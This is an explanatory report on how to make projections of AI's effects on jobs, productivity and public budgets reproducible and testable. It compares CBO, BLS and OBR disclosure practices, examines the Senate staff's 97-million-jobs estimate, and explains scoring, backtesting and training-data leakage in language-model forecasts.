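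In 2002, the White House budget office issued information-quality guidelines that apply to US executive agencies, including BLS. An agency that publishes "influential" information, meaning information likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important policies or business decisions, must disclose enough for qualified outsiders to reproduce the results approximately. If privacy or trade secrets prevent this, the agency must do especially rigorous robustness checks and document them. The budget office updated its instructions in 2019, and a May 2025 executive order required agencies to release the data, models and source code behind influential scientific information, within legal limits.

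The UK government's equivalent is the Aqua Book, which the Treasury first published in 2015 after modelling errors forced ministers to cancel the award of a rail franchise. Under its guidance, departments should match the amount of checking to the stakes, name a person responsible for quality assurance, and record assumptions and uncertainty. Analysis should also be repeatable, but officials can confirm that without publishing the model.

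Under open policy analysis, a voluntary standard promoted by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, analysts should publish their inputs and code, and readers should be able to trace each figure in the final report back through the calculation to its source. With a debt projection built this way, a reader could change the tax rate on capital from 15% to 19% and see the new result.

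The binding rules don't cover many of the people who produce AI projections. The US guidelines don't apply to CBO or congressional staff, because they work for the legislature. Banks, think tanks and AI companies face journal rules only if they submit their work to a journal.

### What CBO, BLS and the OBR publish

CBO publishes much more code than it used to. By April 2026, it had 25 public repositories, including ten models it had posted that February (CBO 2026). An outsider can now run its models of tariff revenue and the Social Security trust funds, and can repeat its evaluation of its own budget forecasts. None of the ten models estimates AI's effect on productivity. CBO has let individual divisions decide whether to post code, and the policy described in CBO (2023) encouraged them to do so.

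In January 2026, CBO told Congress why it holds back the rest. The law forbids it to disclose tax records and other confidential data, and publishing a model without its data can still reveal them. Suppose a model's only confidential input is one company's taxable profit. If CBO had projected receipts of $21 million and then published the model, with its 21% tax rate, anyone could work out that the profit was $100 million. CBO also keeps its work on proposals that legislators haven't made public confidential. It has only about 270 staff, who update its models constantly, and preparing versions for outsiders takes time away from requests by Congress. It doesn't usually quantify the uncertainty in its cost estimates because that would delay them.

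The legal reason is strong for models that calculate taxes from individual returns. It is probably weaker for the assumption that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which rests more on a reading of research than on tax records. CBO has shown that it can document such judgements. In a working paper on the 2025 tax and spending law, CBO (2026) estimates that each extra dollar of demand adds $1.15 to output over four quarters, with a low estimate of $0.38 and a high one of $1.90. A reader who disagrees with the central figure can redo that part of the calculation. For 2027, CBO weights its short-term model at 75% and its long-term model at 25%. If the short-term model put the law's effect on GDP at 1.0% and the long-term model at 0.4%, the published estimate would be 0.85%.

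The Substack writer libertylensecon objects in *A Good Start* that outsiders can see parts of CBO's work but can't follow an estimate through to the final score. The writer also calls the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose revenue estimates CBO uses, a "black box". The *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025), a House bill, would require CBO to publish its models, data and computations. Partial releases can still be useful. Representative Lloyd Smucker told CBO that the Budget Lab at Yale had used CBO's code for capital taxes to build an open-source model of policy changes.

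BLS publishes its occupational projections, the reasons behind them and evaluations of its past projections. Outsiders can't repeat the judgement about how far to change an occupation's share of an industry, because no formula turns the analysts' evidence into a number. BLS also promises employers that it will keep their individual survey answers confidential.

The OBR goes further than either agency in one respect by publishing the code of its main economic model, most recently in October 2025. But running the code won't reproduce the OBR's forecast, because the OBR's leaders make the main judgements that go into the model. The OBR says that two forecasters with the same model could produce very different forecasts. To reproduce a particular forecast, an outsider would need every judgement as a number. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, notes that the OBR publishes much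 of the evidence behind its judgements. In July and August 2026, the OBR also published articles on its smaller economic model and its inflation modelling (OBR, 2026).

The OBR keeps some information private because it shares models with the Treasury. Under their *Memorandum of Understanding*, each agrees to consult the other before disclosing information that is restricted or commercially sensitive, or that could harm policymaking. Departments also prepare the first estimate of what a new policy will cost. The OBR questions the departments and suggests changes until it can endorse the figure as "reasonable and central", and they have always reached agreement so far. Outsiders therefore have to trust that the OBR asked the right questions. The law provides a partial safeguard by requiring the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, which can be done without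 access to the model.

### Why AI estimates are harder to reproduce

Many exposure scores come from a language model that a company runs on its own servers. If the company updates or withdraws the model, the researcher's code no longer produces the same ratings. BLS's exposure categories, for example, draw partly on ratings by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders can't regenerate once OpenAI withdraws the model.

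Researchers can solve much of this by publishing every rating with the full prompt, the exact model version, the settings and the date. Anyone can then reproduce all the later steps, even if the model is no longer available. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, would let outsiders repeat the rating step too, though it may be less capable than the best commercial models. Neither measure shows that the ratings are correct.

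ADP's payroll records and people's conversations with Claude or Copilot contain personal information, so the companies can't simply publish them. The American Economic Association's policy allows for such data, so a study can comply even if most readers can never run its analysis. Without the payroll records, for example, a reader can't find out why some estimates changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their data processing.

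Because Anthropic and Microsoft released aggregate scores or usage shares for each occupation or task, Yin and Ogut could show how strongly the results depended on who uses each product. They could not check how the companies' language models had matched private conversations to work activities. The companies could let an independent team label a sample of conversations under a confidentiality agreement and publish how often its labels match the models'.

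### Companies that measure their own products

OpenAI researchers led the work on the most influential exposure ratings, Anthropic's economists produced the observed exposure measure and the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, and Microsoft scored jobs using Copilot conversations. All three companies sell the technology whose effects they measured.

The company's interest could bias the results in either direction. High exposure scores make a product look powerful, which helps to sell it, whereas evidence of job losses invites taxes and regulation. Anthropic has published both a scenario in which unemployment reaches nearly 12% and a study that found almost no change in unemployment among exposed workers. Readers therefore can't correct for the company's interest by raising or lowering its estimates.

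A company's interest in the results could have more influence on what outsiders don't see, such as the studies it never publishes or the usage data it holds back. The published papers can't rule this out, and they don't show that it has happened. Disclosing who paid for a study helps readers look for such problems but doesn't remove them. Independent data are a better check. Humlum and Vestergaard studied chatbots using Danish government records, so no AI company controlled the figures for pay and hours.

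Other forecasters have interests too. Banks sell advice to investors deciding whether to buy AI shares, and politicians use estimates to support their proposals. It would be inconsistent to discount a company's study because of its source but accept a campaigner's estimate without the same scrutiny.

### Checking a pessimistic estimate and an optimistic one

On 6 October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million US jobs in ten years. That is more than six times Goldman Sachs's figure of 15 million displaced workers, and about 61% of the wage and salary jobs outside agriculture in 2024. His office's announcement, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, put "nearly 100 million" in the headline.

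The Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025) confirms that the figure came from a language model. The staff used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to classify 15,638 O*NET tasks from 774 occupations by whether AI or automated machinery could do them within ten years fully, partially, with a human in the loop, or not at all. The staff counted core tasks double, averaged the ratings into a score for each occupation, and converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced. They then multiplied each percentage by the occupation's 2023 employment and added up the results.

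The report doesn't give the prompt, the individual ratings or the rule for converting a score into displaced workers. The missing rule could greatly change the total. Suppose an occupation has 20 equally weighted tasks, and the model rates 4 as fully automatable, 6 as partially automatable, 6 as automatable with a human in the loop, and 4 as impossible to automate. A rule that counts only the fully automatable tasks would treat 20% of the work as displaced, while one that counts every task except the impossible ones would treat 80% as displaced.

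| Possible conversion rule | Workers displaced |
|---|---|
| Count only fully automatable tasks | 20% |
| Count full automation as 1, partial as ⅔ and human in the loop as ⅓ | 50% |
| Count every task that AI could help to automate | 80% |

All three rules also treat exposure as displacement, with no allowance for adoption costs, extra demand or new tasks.

Of the 20 occupations on the staff's list of largest losses, 15 would lose more than half their jobs within ten years. Losses that steep were rare in Handel's figures for 1999 to 2018. AI could break with that history, but the staff offered no evidence that it would on this scale. They did write that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called the result "one potential future", in which companies adopt AI aggressively. The 97 million is therefore a scenario, and quoting it as a forecast misuses it.

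Economists who study the same questions about AI reach different answers. Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is among the more optimistic estimates in the economics literature.

| Question | Senate staff: 97 million jobs | Aghion and Bunel: 0.68 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reader see the inputs? | Tasks and employment are public, but the AI ratings aren't in the report | Yes, with the studies they come from |
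| Can a reader recalculate the result? | No, because the conversion rule is missing | Yes, by multiplying four numbers |
| Is there a range? | No | 0.07 to 1.24 points |
| Is there a comparison with past technologies? | Quotes research on past automation but doesn't test the estimate against it | Yes, with electricity and the internet boom |
| Has anyone tested it against the outcome? | No | No |
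| What interest might the producers have? | Sanders proposes a robot tax and a 32-hour week | Aghion co-chaired a French government commission that recommended heavy investment in AI |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate may be wrong, because its four inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic, but a critic can replace any input and recalculate.

Whether outsiders can reproduce an estimate depends on its documentation, not on whether it is gloomy or hopeful. The Senate staff could supply most of what is missing by publishing the prompt, the 15,638 ratings and the conversion rule. Outsiders could then apply the other conversion rules to the same ratings and see how far the total moves from 97 million.

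## How could a projection be tested before its outcome is known?

The Senate staff's 97 million jobs and Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year are both projections for the mid-2030s. Governments will act on such numbers long before the outcomes are known. But whoever publishes a projection can now decide how others should score it and can test parts of it.

### A claim that others can score

Almost no outcome could disprove the claim that "AI will wipe out entry-level office jobs", because it has no date, no number and no definition of an office job. An invented forecast that could be scored is that US employment of 22–25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations will be at least 25% lower in June 2029 than in November 2022, with a probability of 60% if national unemployment stays below 6% over that period. Exposure would be measured by the ratings that Eloundou and colleagues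 published in 2023.

The forecaster also has to name the data source in advance. ADP's payroll records and the Census Bureau's survey show very different gaps for young workers, so a forecaster who picks the source afterwards can often find one that supports the projection.

A forecast that applies only if unemployment stays below 7% can't be scored if unemployment reaches 7%, and a forecaster who adds enough such conditions will never be wrong. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) also separates conditional forecasts from causal ones. Suppose someone forecasts high youth unemployment if most firms adopt AI, and then a recession raises youth unemployment and pushes firms to adopt AI to save money. The conditional forecast comes true even if AI has eliminated no jobs. A claim about AI's effect therefore also needs a comparison group.

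### Deciding which errors matter

A loss function assigns a penalty to each error, and errors of the same size can have very different penalties. For a finance ministry, underestimating lost revenue is worse than overestimating it by the same amount. When Congress changed the tax code in 1981 to offer tax-deferred Individual Retirement Accounts, analysts substantially underestimated the lost revenue because many more taxpayers used the accounts than they had projected. The National Research Council's *Improving the Tools and Uses of Policy Analysis* (1991), a chapter of its report on policy models, criticizes legislators for treating the estimate as certain.

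The analyst should choose the loss function and the naive benchmark before seeing any results. In an example with invented numbers, an economy has five occupations with an average exposure of 40%. An exposure model assumes that over four years an occupation loses 5% of its share of jobs for every 10 points of exposure above the average, and gains at the same rate below it. Clerks are 20 points above average, so they lose 10% of their 30% share, or 3 points. The constant-share rule, which BLS uses as its benchmark, predicts that each occupation will keep its 2022 share, while the trend rule predicts that the change from 2018 to 2022 will repeat.

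| Occupation | Exposure | Share in 2018 | Share in 2022 (constant-share rule) | Trend rule for 2026 | Exposure model for 2026 | Actual share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 60% | 33 | 30 | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| Programmers | 80% | 8 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 10.5 |
| Nurses | 30% | 18 | 20 | 22 | 21 | 23 |
| Drivers | 20% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 27.5 | 26 |
| Cooks | 20% | 16 | 15 | 14 | 16.5 | 15.5 |
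| Total error | | | 10 | 7 | 9 | |

The exposure model has a smaller total error than the constant-share rule but a larger one than the trend rule, so by that measure it is no improvement on extending the past trend in a straight line.

Now suppose the user is a retraining agency that serves only clerks and programmers. Projecting a share too high leaves workers without help, so the agency counts each point too high as three times as bad as each point too low. The trend rule was 2 points too high for clerks and 1.5 too high for programmers, so its loss is 3 × 3.5 = 10.5. The exposure model was 2 points too high for clerks and 2.5 too low for programmers, so its loss is 6 + 2.5 = 8.5. The constant-share rule's loss is 15.5. The exposure model is best for this agency, but an analyst who chose the loss function after seeing the results could make either the exposure model or the trend rule rank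 first.

### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score measures forecasts that come as probabilities. It is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

In the same invented economy, the exposure model gives each occupation a probability that its share will fall. The naive benchmark is 40% for every occupation, because shares fell in two of the five between 2018 and 2022.

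| Occupation | Model's probability of a fall | Did the share fall? | Model's squared error | Benchmark's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Programmers | 70% | No | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Nurses | 30% | No | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Drivers | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Cooks | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | | | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The model scores better than the benchmark here. If it had given clerks and programmers a probability of 100% and the other occupations zero, it would have scored 0.20, no better than the benchmark, because the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily. Five occupations are also too few to show skill, since one outcome can change the score. If programmers' share had fallen, the model would have scored 0.06.

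### Freezing the model and running it on the past

After publishing a projection, the modeller should archive the model, its data and its results unchanged. The National Research Council recommended this for all major policy analyses, because an evaluator needs the original version to rerun the projection with the economic conditions that actually occurred.

The same chapter describes backcasting and a stricter test called ex post forecasting, in which an analyst uses data from an earlier year to project a recent one. The TRIM2 researchers did this in their 16-version experiment. For AI, an analyst could start with employment in November 2022 and project it to 2026. The panel advised testing several periods, including calm ones, but so far there is only one for generative AI, and it began in the aftermath of a pandemic.

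Hindsight can influence the choice of inputs in such a test. An analyst working in 2026 already knows that young people's employment has weakened in exposed occupations, and may choose the exposure score that shows this. Bagnoli and colleagues, for example, picked the score that best matched employment declines. Choosing the inputs with data up to 2024 and testing the model on later years helps a little, but the analyst probably already knows from the news what happened in those years.

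Revised data cause a second problem. According to *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), statisticians revise each US payroll figure 12.9 times on average, each GDP figure 10.3 times and each unemployment figure 1.9 times. A model that starts from today's version of the 2022 figures uses information that no forecaster had in 2022. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive of every published version, so analysts can use the figures as published at the time.

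### When the rater has already read the outcome

Hindsight is harder to remove from language models, because their training text may describe the events they are supposed to predict. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o whether US GDP growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that cutoff and 98.0% for quarters after it, so the instruction made no difference. It was right only 40% of the time for quarters after October 2023, when its training data ended.

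The same could happen with exposure scores. If a model has read about copywriters losing work, it may rate copywriting as highly exposed, and a backcast using those ratings will then appear to predict the losses. The GPT-4 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues are safer, because early versions of GPT-4 had learned from text only up to September 2021. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. That knowledge wouldn't change a number extracted from a document, but it could change a judgment about whether something is a risk.

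Even a little leaked information about the outcome distorts a forecast's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that if leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, it removes w(2 − w) of the Brier error. Suppose a forecast made without leaked information is 60% and the event happens, for an error of 0.16. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 80%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.04.

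The usual check for leaked outcomes compares a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the cutoffs, and it still flagged four of them. Models have more information about the period just before their cutoff, so their accuracy declines with time even when no outcomes have leaked. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or comparing the model with another whose training text can't include the outcomes.

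Two other studies suggest that instructions can't keep later information out of a model's answers. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models the same economic statistics and the same instruction to ignore later events, but changed the date that the prompt gave as today. One version used a date far beyond the model's release. A model that followed the instruction would make the same forecasts whichever date it was given, but none of the models tested did. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures for past GDP growth blended the first published estimates with later revisions, whichever of the two it was asked for.

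*DatedGPT* (2026) takes a cleaner approach by training a separate model from scratch for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only text up to that year. These models are far smaller than leading commercial ones, so they may give poor estimates of what AI can do. The other solution is to score only outcomes that nobody knew when the model was trained. This requires waiting, but much less than ten years if the test covers one link at a time.

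### Testing the links and varying them together

| Link | What to record | Simple rule to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to use | Share of workers in each occupation who use AI next year | This year's share |
| Use to time saved | Results of trials that haven't reported yet | Average saving in earlier trials |
| Time saved to hiring | Payrolls of firms before and after they adopt AI | Each firm's earlier trend |
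| Job loss to public budgets | Benefit claims and tax receipts after a past wave of layoffs | Average cost per worker in an earlier wave |

*Who Counts as Exposed?* offers a small test of the first link. Across 756 occupations, the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues correlated at 0.64 with observed exposure, Anthropic's usage-based measure. A new score, whose rating model received extra context and calibration, correlated at 0.69. The improvement is larger than chance would normally produce, but both scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with observed exposure, so the new score orders occupations no better. The test also covers only one company's users.

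The second link could be tested by copying the design of a study on a different question. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) used language models to predict the results of economic experiments from researchers' preregistered plans. It compared 3,068 forecasts, for 39 papers, with results released after the models' training cutoffs. The forecasts were more accurate than two naive benchmarks, an effect of zero and the average effect in other papers. Anyone projecting AI's effect on growth could likewise register predictions for trials of AI tools, and learn within a year or two whether the assumed labour saving holds outside customer service, writing and programming.

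A projection can be far off even if each of its links tests well, because small errors in the same direction compound. If each of four links is 20% too high, the result is about twice what it should be (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), and if each is 20% too low, the result is about 60% too low. Analysts should therefore vary the components together. Replacing all of Acemoglu's inputs with Aghion and Bunel's, for example, moved the result far more than replacing any one of them. A model with three exposure scores, two adoption speeds and two demand elasticities has 12 versions, and its authors can publish all 12 results.

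Modellers should also publish scores and updates on dates set in advance, so that they can't wait for a flattering moment. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and AI systems predict events, does something similar with its expert panels. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) answered the same question about AI's importance in 2040 twice, nine months apart. On a ten-point scale, superforecasters raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06. Modellers should keep the earlier projection on record when they publish an update. If they lower a ten-year projection in year eight, evaluators should score both versions.

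### What if AI has no precedent?

Many economists and technologists would object that we can learn little from these tests, because no earlier technology could do so many kinds of thinking. A model that perfectly fits the effects of computers may fail for a technology that also competes for the jobs displaced workers would move into. The National Research Council gave a milder warning in 1991 that past errors are a poor guide to future ones if the data, the model or the policy question has changed.

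The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976, known as the Lucas critique. Statistical relationships reflect how people behaved under past conditions, including what they expected governments and employers to do. When those conditions change, people may behave differently, and the relationships can break down. Goldman Sachs's elasticity of 0.6 comes from periods when a displaced typist could expect to find other office work, so it could be wrong for AI even if it was right for every past technology. Similarly, if a government promised payments to workers displaced by AI, employers and staff would have a reason to describe ordinary redundancies as AI displacement, and past claim rates would not show how many would do so.

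Forecasts can also change what they predict. If students read that accounting jobs will disappear and choose other subjects, accountants may become scarce and keep their jobs. If employers read the same forecast and stop hiring trainees, it comes true whatever AI can do. This may partly explain the early fall in hiring that Tucker found. Forecasters can't prevent these effects, but they can publish separate forecasts of what AI will be able to do, what firms will adopt and whom they will hire. A published forecast affects what AI can do much less than it affects hiring.

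The lack of a precedent is a much bigger problem for testing projections of the whole economy than for testing individual links in a model. Researchers can already time workers with and without an AI tool, or record which firms buy one. Some links also have precedents, since tax systems respond to lost wages in much the same way whatever caused the loss. But testing links separately can't show how an economy would behave with only a few tasks left for people, which is where the models disagree most.

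Another approach is to use several models built on different principles, such as Hulten's formula, a historical comparison with electricity, and a model in which the remaining human tasks limit output. The range of their projections is a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, because the models may all share a mistake. The National Research Council panel pointed out that even an embarrassingly wide range is useful. If a proposal could cost anywhere from $5 billion to $20 billion, legislators should give more weight to other considerations, such as who gains and who loses.

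Governments can also choose policies that work acceptably well in every scenario. The next table shows invented total costs, in billions of dollars, for three ways of preparing for job displacement.

| Policy | Few jobs lost | Moderate losses | Severe losses | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 40 | 200 | 140 |
| Support that expands when unemployment rises | 10 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
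| Large permanent programme | 80 | 70 | 60 | 80 |

Regret is the extra cost compared with the best policy for that scenario. The second policy is the cheapest in only one scenario, but its regret never exceeds $30 billion. A government can adopt it without agreeing on how likely each scenario is, but it still has to agree on which scenarios to include. If it left out the severe scenario, doing nothing would look as good as the second policy, because the largest regret for each would be $10 billion.

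### What expert forecasters expected

Researchers can compare any model's projections with expert forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, economists gave a 14% chance that the world in 2030 would most resemble a rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms everyone at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. They gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario, in which AI is still well beyond AI at the time of the survey. Yet they forecast economic growth of about 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in most official and private forecasts.

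In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. Their 80% range for annual growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%. Many justified their forecasts with precedents, noting that electricity took decades to raise productivity and that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The panel's forecasts are therefore still open to the objection that AI has no precedent.

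Economists in the survey also judged how six policies would work in both the expected and the rapid scenario. They favoured retraining support most, at 72%. They thought it would add 0.2 points to growth and bring about 2.8 million more people into the labour force in the rapid scenario by 2030, and gave it a 10% chance of becoming law. These are modest, untested guesses, but asking about each policy in more than one scenario is the right way to look for one that does acceptably in all of them.

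Economic forecasts for 2030 can't be checked for years, but forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked much sooner, and most have been too low. In the April–May 2026 forecasting round, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, the research organisation METR measured 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models.

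Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress, including his own. He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more than most forecasters expected, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are among the most famous problems in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the 5% forecast has a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)² ≈ 0.90.

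Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress and gave dated numbers that could be checked later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. Todd also notes that most forecasters, including him, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. So forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities have been roughly right about the economy so far.

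### Models that assume fixed capabilities

Many models of AI's effect on jobs hold its abilities fixed, often without saying so. BLS's theoretical exposure sources and Acemoglu's 23% share of profitable tasks, for example, both describe the AI of 2024 or earlier. Todd's results imply that such inputs will usually be too low by the end of a ten-year projection. In Acemoglu's formula, raising the exposed share of GDP from 20% to 40% and the profitable share from 23% to 50% gives

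0.40 × 0.50 × 0.144 ≈ 2.9%

over the decade, more than four times his 0.66%. Nobody knows whether those are the right values for 2034, but a modeller can publish the result for several dated levels of capability, and later replace the assumed level with the actual one. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* similarly recommends checking exposure ratings again at regular intervals.

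Extending a trend in capability also requires the right scale. Todd admits that he once treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%. When progress is exponential, it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%.

Faster progress in AI capability doesn't justify an equally large increase in projected job losses. The FrontierMath result in September was about three times Todd's forecast for the end of the year, but people did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025, only about 1.4 times the 4% that most forecasters expected. Modellers should therefore forecast capability and adoption separately, with dated values for each, and score each against its own data.
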